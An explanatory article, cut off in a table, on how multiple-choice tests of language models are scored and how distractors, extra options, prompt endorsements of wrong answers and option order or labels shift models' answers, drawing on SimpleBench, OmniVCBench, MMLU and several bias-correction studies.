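# Misleading answer options and repeated runs in multiple-choice reasoning tests of language models

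## What does a multiple-choice score measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. A multiple-choice test gives the model a question and a fixed list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. The model's score is the share of questions on which it picks that answer. These tests are among the most common ways to compare models, since a computer can grade them without having to judge prose. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to the Kansas Silent Reading Test, which Frederick Kelley devised in 1914 as an efficient measure of pupils' reading. By their count, multiple-choice tasks made up 71% of the tests in the document that OpenAI published with its model GPT-4. They estimate that only about 7% of the requests in a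 collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare answers.

Each question, or item, consists of a stem, which is the question text without the answers, and a set of options, usually labeled with letters. The key is the option that the test writers mark as correct, and the other options are distractors. With m options, a model that guessed blindly would be right one time in m on average. This chance level is 25% with four options and 16.7% with six.

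*FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of school exercises and pupils' answers, describes a good distractor as "wrong for a reason". In its example, 1/2 + 1/3, the correct answer is 5/6. A pupil who adds the numerators and the denominators separately gets the distractor 2/5, while the distractor 1/5 is harder to trace to a particular error.

### An item about ice cubes

SimpleBench, a test of everyday-reasoning problems and trick questions, has a public item that works the same way. Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five more at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The options, from A to F, are 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5. *Public Simple Bench Questions*,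 a page where the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis reprints the item, gives the answer as B, 0, and adds that the cubes "likely melted".

The stem looks like a school exercise in averages. Four minutes at an average of five cubes a minute make 20 cubes, so if x is the unstated number, 4 + 5 + x + 0 = 20 and x = 11. By the end of minute three, Beth has put in 4 + 5 + 11 = 20 cubes. The arithmetic is correct, but a solver who forgets that ice melts in a hot pan will choose 20, or 11 if they stop after solving for x. The option 5 repeats the average given in the stem. No equally simple calculation gives 30 or 10.

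The two main distractors, 20 and 30, both score zero, but they give different information about the mistake. A model that answers 20 can set up and solve the equation but has not taken the pan into account. A model that answers 30 has made some mistake that the item does not identify. Some other errors lead to totals that are not among the options. A solver who averages over three minutes instead of four gets x = 6 and a total of 15, and has a reason to recheck the work because neither number is listed.

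### How evaluators read the choice

An evaluator can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without having it write anything. The evaluator feeds in the stem and the lettered options, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and so on as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) describes this method and a variant without letters, which scores the text of each option separately and averages over its tokens so that long options are not at a disadvantage. Using probabilities suited the models of around 2020 because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that evaluators could not interpret what they wrote.

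Later models do follow instructions, so an evaluator can ask for a letter immediately and read the reply. The written letter can differ from the one the model gives the highest probability. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on MMLU, a widely used four-option test covering 57 subjects. For the small chat model Llama2-7b, they differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by the written answer but 34.9% by letter probabilities. For Mixtral, the most accurate of the six models tested, they differed on only 9.0%. Chat models often open with a word like "Sure", or refuse, so the first token may not be a letter.

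Testers usually let current models reason first and then extract a final letter. *SimpleBench*, a description of that test by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes the standard prompt, which tells the model to think step by step and finish with "Final Answer: X". A short program then searches the output for the letter. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning raised the score of the model Qwen3-14B on MMLU from 75.7%, measured by letter probabilities, to 83.8%. But the score also depends on the search program. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, the same model scored 13.0% under a rule that accepts only a few exact phrases and 65.2% under a rule that allows for more wordings.

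The choice of method can affect scores even when evaluators take care. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three sound methods gave 75.2%, 75.8% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, which is below chance, because it looked for the letter's probability at the start of a chat-style reply, where the letter did not reliably appear. An error that large is easy to notice, but the two-point spread among the sound methods is harder to spot and is enough to reorder models that score within a point or two of each other.

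### Temperature and the distribution over options

Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. Temperature, T, controls how random this draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives the ice-cube options 0, 20 and 11 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the model picks 0, the correct answer, every time. If 20 had the highest probability instead, lowering T towards zero would make the model answer incorrectly every time.

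This may partly explain why temperature has little effect on average scores. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models a multiple-choice exam at a range of temperatures and found no statistically significant change in performance between 0 and 1.

When a model reasons before answering, each token of the reasoning is subject to chance, and an early sentence about the hot pan can determine which option the model picks. The probability of answering 0 is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in 0. Nobody can compute that total directly, so evaluators estimate it by running the question several times and counting how often the model answers 0. A model's answer to an item is therefore best seen as a probability distribution over the options, with each run as one draw. Setting the temperature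 to zero removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical text. Verma found that replacing one component of the software that runs a model changed the output on 39 to 55% of prompts.

A model that lacks the information to answer a question may not spread its choices evenly across the options. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o nine three-option reading questions without their passages, asking each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

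### Four properties of a set of answers

A single percentage cannot fully describe the results of several runs. In the invented results below, one model answers three six-option questions five times each. The last column counts its correct answers in five more runs, after the evaluator reorders the options.

| Question | Key | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Right | Right after reordering |
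|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B | B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | D | A | A | A | A | A | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | C | C | E | C | C | F | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which here is 8 of 15, or 53.3%. The first run alone would have given 66.7%, and the second alone 33.3%.

Reliability is the share of questions that the model gets right in every run. Only question 1 qualifies, so the model's reliability is 33.3%. Another model could have the same accuracy but zero reliability if it got two of the questions right three times each and the third right twice.

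Consistency is how often repeated runs give the same answer, whether or not it is right. The model is perfectly consistent on questions 1 and 2, although it always gets question 2 wrong. Its answers to question 3 vary, so a user who repeats the question can see that something is uncertain, but repeating question 2 would not reveal a problem.

Robustness is how little a model's answers change when the evaluator alters something that should not matter, such as the order of the options. The model seemed strongest on Question 1, but it answered correctly in only two of five runs after the options were reordered. More runs of the original version would not have revealed this, because measuring robustness requires changing the item.

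SimpleBench publishes the average accuracy over five runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview once led its leaderboard with 76.4%. A model that always answers the same 76.4% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest would get this score, and its reliability would also be 76.4%. A model with a 76.4% chance of answering each question correctly in each run would be expected to get the same score, but it would answer only about 26% of the questions correctly in all five runs (0.764⁵).

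### The correction for guessing

Some right answers are luck, and test-makers have a standard way of taking the luck out. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the m options on the rest. Its raw score s will be

s = k + (1 − k)/m,

and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Corrected for chance, a raw score of 76.4% on six-option questions becomes (0.764 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 71.7%. A model at chance level scores 0% and a perfect model still scores 100%.

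On a single test where every item has six options, the correction increases the differences between the models' scores by a fifth but cannot change their order. By November 2026, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable as the top model with 81.9%, against 83.7% for a group of nine people. The corrected figures are 78.3% and 80.4%.

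The correction is more useful for comparing scores across formats. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, applies it because a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a format where guessing yields 0.5, but is well above chance on a four-option item. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies.

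Negative marking, long used in school exams, gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(m − 1) for a wrong one, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. A model's average mark equals the corrected score if it answers every question, and the two can differ only if the model is allowed to abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models with negative marking and the option to abstain. It found that the ranking stayed close to the one by plain accuracy, and that GPT-5 rarely abstained.

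The correction formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among all the options when it does not know the answer. It turns a raw score of 76.4% on six-option items into 71.7%. That figure is too low if the model always picks a tempting distractor, such as 20, when it does not know the answer. It then never gets an item right by luck, so it knows the full 76.4%. On the ice-cube item alone, a model that answers 20 in every run gets a corrected score of −0.2, worse than blind guessing. Weak distractors make the corrected score too high. If the model can always rule out four of the six options and guesses evenly between the other two, a raw 76.4% means that it knows only 52.8%.

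Evidence shows that wrong answers cluster on particular distractors, a familiar pattern in school and university classes. In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026) treat clustering on one distractor as a sign of a shared misconception and an even spread as a sign of guessing. Language models' wrong answers cluster too. When the models that Liu and colleagues tested on four-option school questions answered incorrectly, they chose the students' most popular wrong answer about 49 to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three distractors.

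Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" option because the question or its answer key is flawed. Among 37 models tested on MMLU-Pro, Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

A common argument for repeated runs rests on the same assumption. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing at random among five options would be right ten times out of ten about once in ten million tries. That figure holds if the model guesses afresh in each run. A model with a fixed preference for one option, like GPT-4o on three of Bradley's questions, in effect guesses once and repeats that guess. If the preferred option is the correct answer, the model will be right all ten times.

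## What happens when the wrong options are made more tempting or more numerous?

SimpleBench, the test with the ice-cube question, has 213 questions with six options each. Some are about space and time, some are about social situations, and some are trick questions that depend on their wording. Each model's score comes from five runs, usually at a temperature of 0.7. In the standard prompt, which Epoch AI reproduces, the model is told that it always picks "the most realistic answer". This helps somewhat, since a realistic view of the ice-cube question includes the hot pan. SimpleBench's makers also gave some models a prompt designed for the test, but it raised scores only slightly.

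According to *SimpleBench: Claude Fable 5.1's Everyday Reasoning and Human Baseline* (2026), by the browser company Tabbit, the human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. Each answered 25 questions drawn at random, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question, whereas a model's score is based on 1,065 answers.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench when the benchmark covered only 13 models. By November 2025, the leaderboard listed 51 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.4% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. In 2026, Claude Fable scored 81.9%, 1.8 points below the human baseline.

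In Tabbit's copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard from 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 (86.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro (86.5%) score above the human baseline, and GPT-6 Astra (83.6%) scores just below it. The introduction on SimpleBench's site does not reflect these newer results. According to the introduction, Claude Fable is the top model and people outperform every model tested. Fable 5.1 leads the nine people who set the baseline by 2.9 points, equivalent to six or seven of their 225 answers, so different volunteers or a different draw of questions could reverse the result.

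GPT-4o mini scored 10.7% on the 2025 leaderboard, averaging about 23 correct answers out of 213. Blind guessing would be expected to score 16.7%, or 35 to 36 correct answers. To score that far below chance, a model has to pick the distractors more often than a guesser would, as it would if it always answered 20 to the ice-cube question.

We cannot tell from SimpleBench's scores how much of the difficulty comes from the distractors. A misleading stem could lead a model to the wrong answer of 20 ice cubes even without any options. Asking the same questions without options would help to separate the two causes, as would changing only the distractors.

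### The same questions with different distractors

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested an extreme case by replacing the distractors with city names. They gave three small open models 1,000 questions from each of four tests. Average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6% on MMLU, and from 73.3% to 98.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The questions and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the whole difference comes from the distractors. The models did not need more knowledge to get the higher scores, since an answer about cell membranes stands out among Paris, Seoul and Tokyo even to someone who knows no biology.

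Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIVCBENCH*, by contrast, made distractors out of mistakes that models had made. Their test has 6,077 questions about figures from cell-biology papers, each with six options. They first put every question, without options, to three models twelve times each. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5 against the reference answer. Replies that scored 2 or less went into a pool of errors, and the researchers preferred errors that several models had made.

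Another model then rewrote up to five of these errors per question. It kept the wrong inference but matched the correct answer's grammar, units and level of detail. Each distractor had to be between 95% and 125% as long as the correct answer. A reviewer removed duplicates and any options that were irrelevant or not clearly wrong. Three PhD-level cell biologists then checked every item separately, and an item entered the test only if all three approved it.

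One item shows how close the distractors come to the key. The question is whether losing the gene C8orf4 affects the self-renewal of liver cancer stem cells only in established cell lines or more generally. The keyed answer is that the effect is general, because the cells that can start new clusters became more common in two kinds of sample. Three of the five distractors also call the effect general but say these cells became rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly described an increase when it answered in its own words, but it picked one of these three distractors when it was shown the options. The three are nearly identical, so the item contains fewer than five distinct wrong ideas.

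To find out what the construction process contributed, Li and colleagues took a sample of 300 questions and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write new distractors for them. In one version the model wrote them from scratch, and in the other it worked from the pool of real errors. It had the same figure, caption and reference answer each time. The key stayed the same and kept its position. Two other models then took the test, with these results:

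| Source of the distractors | GPT-5.6-sol | Grok-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Written from real errors | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| OmniVCBench's own | 57.3% | 48.3% |

Changing the distractors lowered Grok-4.6's score by 43 points and the other model's by 33. Grok-4.6 was slightly ahead on both easier sets but nine points behind on the hardest.

Distractors written from real errors lowered scores by only 2.7 to 3.7 points compared with distractors written from scratch, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute the rest of the difficulty to the repeated rewriting, the screening and the final audit. They did not test those steps separately, so the experiment does not show which matters most.

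### Hard items and faulty items

Using models' mistakes as distractors can turn a correct or defensible answer into a "wrong" option. The judge treats a reply as an error when it disagrees with the reference answer, but sometimes the reference may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. The item then looks difficult because well-informed models choose the distractor. Preferring errors that many models share adds to the risk, since their agreement may mean that the item itself is at fault, as Bradley found with six of seven MMLU-Pro questions.

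Li and colleagues gave the 300 sampled items to three more PhD-level cell biologists, who had taken no part in the audit. They scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%, and the lowest score includes 17 missing answers that were counted as wrong. The two higher scorers gave the same answer on about 249 (88.0%) of the 283 questions that all three answered. One of them got only 214 of the 300 right, so the two must have chosen the same wrong option on at least 35 questions. Either those distractors are persuasive enough to mislead specialists, or some of the answer keys are wrong.

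The models' answers also give reason to doubt some of the keys. Every model missed the same 471 of the 6,077 items, which could be because the questions are very hard or because the keys are wrong. On at least a tenth of the remaining items, the models that did better on the rest of the test were less likely to choose the key. Test-makers usually treat this as a warning sign, although with only 16 sets of model answers, some items would show this pattern by chance.

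There is also evidence that most of the answer keys are sound. The auditors had already rejected 1,846 of 7,923 candidate items, including 543 on which they disagreed with one another. The two higher-scoring specialists beat GPT-5.6-sol by 14 and 17 points on the same sample, which would be unlikely if the keys were largely arbitrary.

The suspicion is strongest for questions that ask for a hypothesis, because several hypotheses can fit the same figure but only one option is scored as correct. All three specialists did worst on these questions, and the best of them scored 60.5%, compared with 87.4% on questions that ask for an explanation. GPT-5.6-sol scored 39.5% on the hypothesis questions with OmniVCBench's own distractors, but between 90.7% and 98.8% when other models wrote the distractors from just the question and the reference answer. The high scores with weak distractors show that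 the key is recognisable as a good answer, but not that it is better than every option in the harder set. Experts could settle this by reviewing the items on which specialists and strong models chose the same distractor.

Very weak distractors can help to find faulty items, because when a model prefers a random city to the key, the item may be at fault. Song and Park reviewed 30 such failures and judged nine to be possible faults in the tests. In one MMLU question about the probability of rolling a three, spreadsheet software had turned the answer 1/6 into the date "6-Jan". In another, the key named destruction of the ozone layer as a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things. The other 21 failures came from the method itself. For example, Tokyo is a good answer to a question about where to go to try blowfish. The method also missed most of the known faults in a set of 373 MMLU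 questions that experts had already checked, flagging only two of the nine they considered flawed.

### From four options to a hundred

In 2024, MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from MMLU's four to as many as ten. With ten options, chance accuracy falls from 25% to 10%. Its questions are also harder, so comparing scores on the two tests does not isolate the effect of the extra options.

Song and Park made a cleaner comparison. They gave three models the same 1,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, once with the original five options and once with one distractor removed. The fifth option lowers a guesser's score even if it confuses nobody. The correction for guessing gives an estimate of how much. For the model Gemma-2 9B, which scored 85.3% with four options, the share of questions that it knows is

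k = (0.853 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.804.

If the fifth option changed only the odds of a lucky guess, the model would score 0.804 + 0.196/5 = 84.3%. The same calculation for the other two models gives the middle column below.

| Model | Four options | Expected with five, from chance alone | Measured with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 85.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 78.5% | 77.1% | 76.9% |
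| Qwen-2.5 7B | 86.5% | 85.6% | 83.4% |

Gemma and Qwen lost two to three points more than chance explains, so they probably chose the extra distractor on some questions they would otherwise have got right. Chance explains almost all of Llama's loss.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tested much longer lists. The model sees a set of Korean sentences and has to find the only one with a spelling or spacing mistake, so the distractors are the correct sentences. They used the same 30 incorrect sentences throughout, with lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. For each sentence and list length, they drew new distractors and shuffled the order 1,000 times. They ran the test with an easier pool of distractors and with a full pool that also included more complicated sentences.

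With the full pool, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 98.8% with four options to 85.7% with a hundred, and the Korean model EXAONE 4.0's fell from 81.2% to 14.0%. The lower odds of a lucky guess explain little of this. By the calculation above, they alone would have reduced EXAONE's score to 75.2%, which accounts for six points of the drop and leaves 61 to be explained by the added distractors. The kind of distractor also mattered, since EXAONE fell only from 99.8% to 71.4% with the easier pool.

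A model's score should fall somewhat as options are added, even if it judges each sentence as well as before, because every extra sentence is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose that a model ranks the key above any one distractor with probability p, independently of the others. It will score p³ against three distractors and p⁹⁹ against 99, so its score with a hundred options should be its four-option score raised to the power 33. For Gemini 3 Pro with the full pool, this gives 0.988³³, or about 67%, but it actually scored 85.7%. One likely reason for the smaller decline is that some of the 30 mistakes are easy to spot whatever the other options are. With the easier pool, EXAONE did worse than the calculation predicts, which is about 95% with a hundred options, given its four-option score of 99.83%.

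EXAONE's sharp drop in accuracy with the full pool was partly due to a preference for early options, which had little to do with the distractors' content. Given a hundred options, it chose one of the first ten 31 percentage points more often than the key appeared there. For another Korean model, HyperCLOVA X Think, the excess was 53 points. Lee and Son also found that accuracy varied much more between incorrect sentences than between trials. Their thousand trials give precise results for these 30 sentences, but results could differ for sentences with other mistakes.

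Longer lists of options also make prompts longer, which could itself lower accuracy. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, using tasks with 5 to 160 options, where accuracy also fell as the list grew. They added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt without changing the options. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the added text changed the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by no more than two points. On MIMIC, which uses hospital records, it lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.5 to 8.5 points. Prompt length may therefore explain some of the decline on the medical task, but Lin and colleagues conclude that it cannot explain the whole pattern.

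They then looked at the log-probability that the model assigned to each option. As the list grew, the key's score fell sharply while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the model loses confidence in the key, rather than that the distractors become stronger. These explanations are hard to separate because the options' probabilities have a fixed total, so the distractors' combined probability rises when the key's falls. That rise can look small on a log scale. If the key falls from 50% to 5%, the distractors together can rise from 50% to 95%, but in natural logarithms the key's score drops by 2.3 while the distractors' combined score rises by only 0.6.

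Changing how the model compares the options gives clearer evidence of why accuracy falls. Lin and colleagues split the options into small groups, then had the model pick a winner from each group and choose among the winners. With 160 options, this raised accuracy by roughly 20 points on both HotpotQA and MIMIC. Combining the answers from several shuffled lists helped about as much. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so a good part of the loss must come from having to compare so many options at once. Step-by-step reasoning improved the model's scores, but they still fell as the list grew.

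### When the prompt endorses a wrong option

A wrong option can become more tempting without any change to its wording. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) added a sentence to the prompt stating that someone had picked a particular wrong option, for example "A subject expert chose option X." They used 1,000 English questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu from a related Indian-language test. Four models answered every question in eleven versions, giving 220,000 answers.

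For each question, the researchers picked one wrong option at random and used it in every misleading version to compare the endorsements fairly. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without an endorsement. The switching rate is the share of these on which the model switched to the endorsed wrong option. Across all models and languages, the rate was 41.1% when the prompt attributed the option to an expert and 12.5% when the prompt attributed it to most people who had seen the question.

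In other versions, the prompt described the source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table gives some of the switching rates by model.

| Model | Expert | Most people | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
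| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

Switching can be reasonable, because an expert's choice is evidence. The models answered 49.2% of the questions correctly on their own, and 84.9% when the prompt had the expert endorse the correct answer. Gemma's behavior makes some sense, since it mostly ignored a source with a poor record and often followed one with a good record. Qwen's is harder to defend, because it switched on about a quarter of the questions whether the source was said to be right 20% or 90% of the time.

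Ravikiran and Vohra ran each version only once per model, at temperature zero and with extended reasoning switched off where possible. If a model's first answer was uncertain, it might have changed in a second run even without an endorsement. One of the eleven versions contained a harmless filler sentence, which could have shown how often this happens, but they did not report how often models moved to the same wrong option in that version. The smallest rates could therefore be ordinary variation, such as the 1.3% of questions on which Claude switched when the wrong option was credited to another AI assistant. The gap between 41.1% and 12.5% is much harder to explain this way, because the expert and majority versions used the same wrong option on the same questions.

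### How a model divides its doubt

Even when nothing in the prompt favors a particular distractor, the probability a model doesn't give to its first choice may be concentrated on one other option. Song and Park measured this using the probabilities that the three small models gave to the letters A to D. They excluded each model's first choice and rescaled the other three probabilities to add up to one. They then calculated the entropy of these three, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, and scaled it so that 0 means one option has all the remaining probability and 1 means the three share it equally.

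Suppose a model gives its first choice 70%, a second option 24.6% and the last two 2.7% each. The second option then has 82% of the remaining probability and the others have 9% each, which gives a value of 0.54. The averages for the four tests ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, so the models divided the remaining probability unevenly on average, but did not usually put all of it on one option. When a model's first choice is wrong, the other three options include the correct answer, so the measure does not describe wrong options alone.

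The averages also hide large differences between models. On CommonsenseQA with four options, Gemma-2 9B averaged 0.75 and Qwen-2.5 7B only 0.32. The models also barely agreed on which MMLU questions had the most concentrated doubt, with an average correlation of just 0.03 between their rankings. One reason may be that there is often very little doubt to divide. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma gave its first choice 98% on average, so the measure mostly describes how it split the remaining 2%.

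These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that models' wrong answers cluster on the distractors students also choose, since two models can pick the same wrong option and still divide the remaining probability quite differently. Because the values for single questions vary so much between models, Song and Park use them only to compare whole tests.

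## Does the order or labelling of the options change the answer?

A model may choose an option because of its position in the list or its label, regardless of what the option says. This selection bias has two possible causes. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as the first or the last. Token bias is a preference for writing a particular label, such as "A". An ordinary test doesn't separate the two, because each letter always appears in the same place. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions from scientific papers chose D on 22 of 50 four-option questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly across the letters. That count doesn't show whether the system prefers the letter D or the last position.

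### How far reordering can move a score

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. They used the answer keys to find the highest and lowest accuracy that reordering the options could produce. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 scored 84.3% in the original order, 94.6% in the most favorable orders and 71.7% in the least favorable. On a logic test, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 13.1 points for GPT-4 and 74.1 points for InstructGPT. An ordinary shuffle would change accuracy far less, because it would help on some questions and hurt on others.

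They suggest that order matters when a model is unsure between its two or three leading options, because position then determines which one it picks. For example, both models were sensitive to order on a question about what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale. The leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". The gap also tended to be larger on tests where the models made more errors.

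Much of the effect came from where the two leading options were placed. On CommonsenseQA, putting the correct answer first and the strongest wrong option last, and then swapping them, reproduced 62.9% of GPT-4's gap. When the two leading options stayed in the first two places and only the others moved, the gap shrank to 22.7% of its original size.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question, which they call an answer-moving attack. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67.2% with the original order, 65.3% when the correct answer was always A and 74.2% when it was always C. Llama-30B therefore trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 14 points with the original order but led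 it by about three when the correct answer was always A.

### Position or letter?

Separating the two causes requires moving the contents and the labels independently. Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom, and then removed them altogether. They measured the bias by calculating the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B and so on, then taking the standard deviation of these accuracies. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with none. They concluded that token bias was the main cause, although several open models, including Llama-30B, kept a clear bias without labels.

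Without the labels, GPT-3.5-turbo also had to write out the whole option, and this change in how it answered can itself matter. In *Look at the Text*, shuffling the options made Gemma-7b's answers vary less when evaluators read its written reply than when they compared letter probabilities. The entropy of its answers, which is zero if they never change, was 0.56 bits for the written replies and 0.87 bits for the probabilities. For Mistral-7b, whose first token usually matched its written answer, the entropy was 0.52 bits with both methods.

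Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, varied order and labels separately and kept the labels in place throughout. Suppose the original list is "A. 0, B. 20". They made three changes:

- Reversing only the labels gives "B. 0, A. 20". A model that always takes the first place still answers 0, but one that always takes the letter A switches to 20.
- Reversing whole lines gives "B. 20, A. 0". Now the model that follows position switches, and the one that follows the letter does not.
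- Reversing the contents under fixed labels gives "A. 20, B. 0", and both models switch.

They asked each question before and after the change and counted how often the answer differed. Three versions of Llama 2 show each of the two causes almost in isolation on Winogrande, a test in which the model picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

| Model | Labels reversed | Lines reversed | Contents reversed |
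|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100% |

The smallest model chose almost entirely by the option's position, and the other two mostly by its letter. All three scored below 50%, the chance level on this two-option test, so they had little other basis for choosing.

Changing the order of the options affected stronger models' answers more than changing the labels did. This held for PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in 17 of 18 comparisons across six tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemini Pro changed 5.7% of its answers when the labels were reversed and 15.7% when the order of the options was reversed.

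This does not necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, who traced GPT-3.5-turbo's bias to the letters, because the two teams used different versions of the model and measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that favor no letter overall, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured only the imbalance between letters. A newer model also seems to follow position more than label. When *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits in a test that hid the question stems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option only 9 to 10% of the time.

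### PriDe, a correction for the preference

Zheng and colleagues also devised a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter depends on two factors, a fixed preference for the letter (the prior) and a belief in the content beside it:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content beside that letter).

Suppose a model answers the ice-cube question with only two options, in both orders.

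| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A. 0, B. 20 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| A. 20, B. 0 | 60% | 40% |

The model answers A both times, so it is right in the first order and wrong in the second. To find the prior, PriDe takes the geometric mean of each column, which is √(0.857 × 0.6) = 0.717 for A and √(0.143 × 0.4) = 0.239 for B. Each content appears once beside each letter, so the beliefs affect both means equally and cancel out of their ratio. That ratio is 3 to 1, so the prior is 75% for A and 25% for B. Dividing the second row by the prior gives 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for the content 20 and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for the content 0. After the correction, 0 scores twice as high as 20 in both orders.

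PriDe runs every rotation on only a small sample of questions, such as 5%. It averages the priors from that sample and applies the result to the remaining questions, which the model answers once. With four options, this takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 passes per question. Using so few passes depends on the preference being similar across questions. PriDe also needs the probability of each letter. GPT-3.5-turbo did not provide these, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. Each letter stays in the same position throughout, so the prior combines position bias and token bias.

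In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested PriDe's effects on 41 open models, using 12 sets of questions. They measured how often answers change separately from which letters the changing answers fall on. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model picks an option with different content in at least one rotation of the options. PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged but spread the changing answers more evenly over the letters. On tests with at least three options, it narrowed the average gap between the best and worst placement of the correct answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points.

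A method from Wei and colleagues, which was compared with PriDe, asks each question in one order and in its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option's content. It narrowed the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. Reversing the order pairs A with D and B with C, which cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but much of the added stability was on wrong options, as the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

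### Newer models and models that reason first

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on eight more recent models. It used about 14,000 MMLU questions, put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and set the temperature to zero. The table gives the difference in points between the best and worst positions for six of the models. "Examples" are five solved questions placed in the prompt before the real one.

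| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
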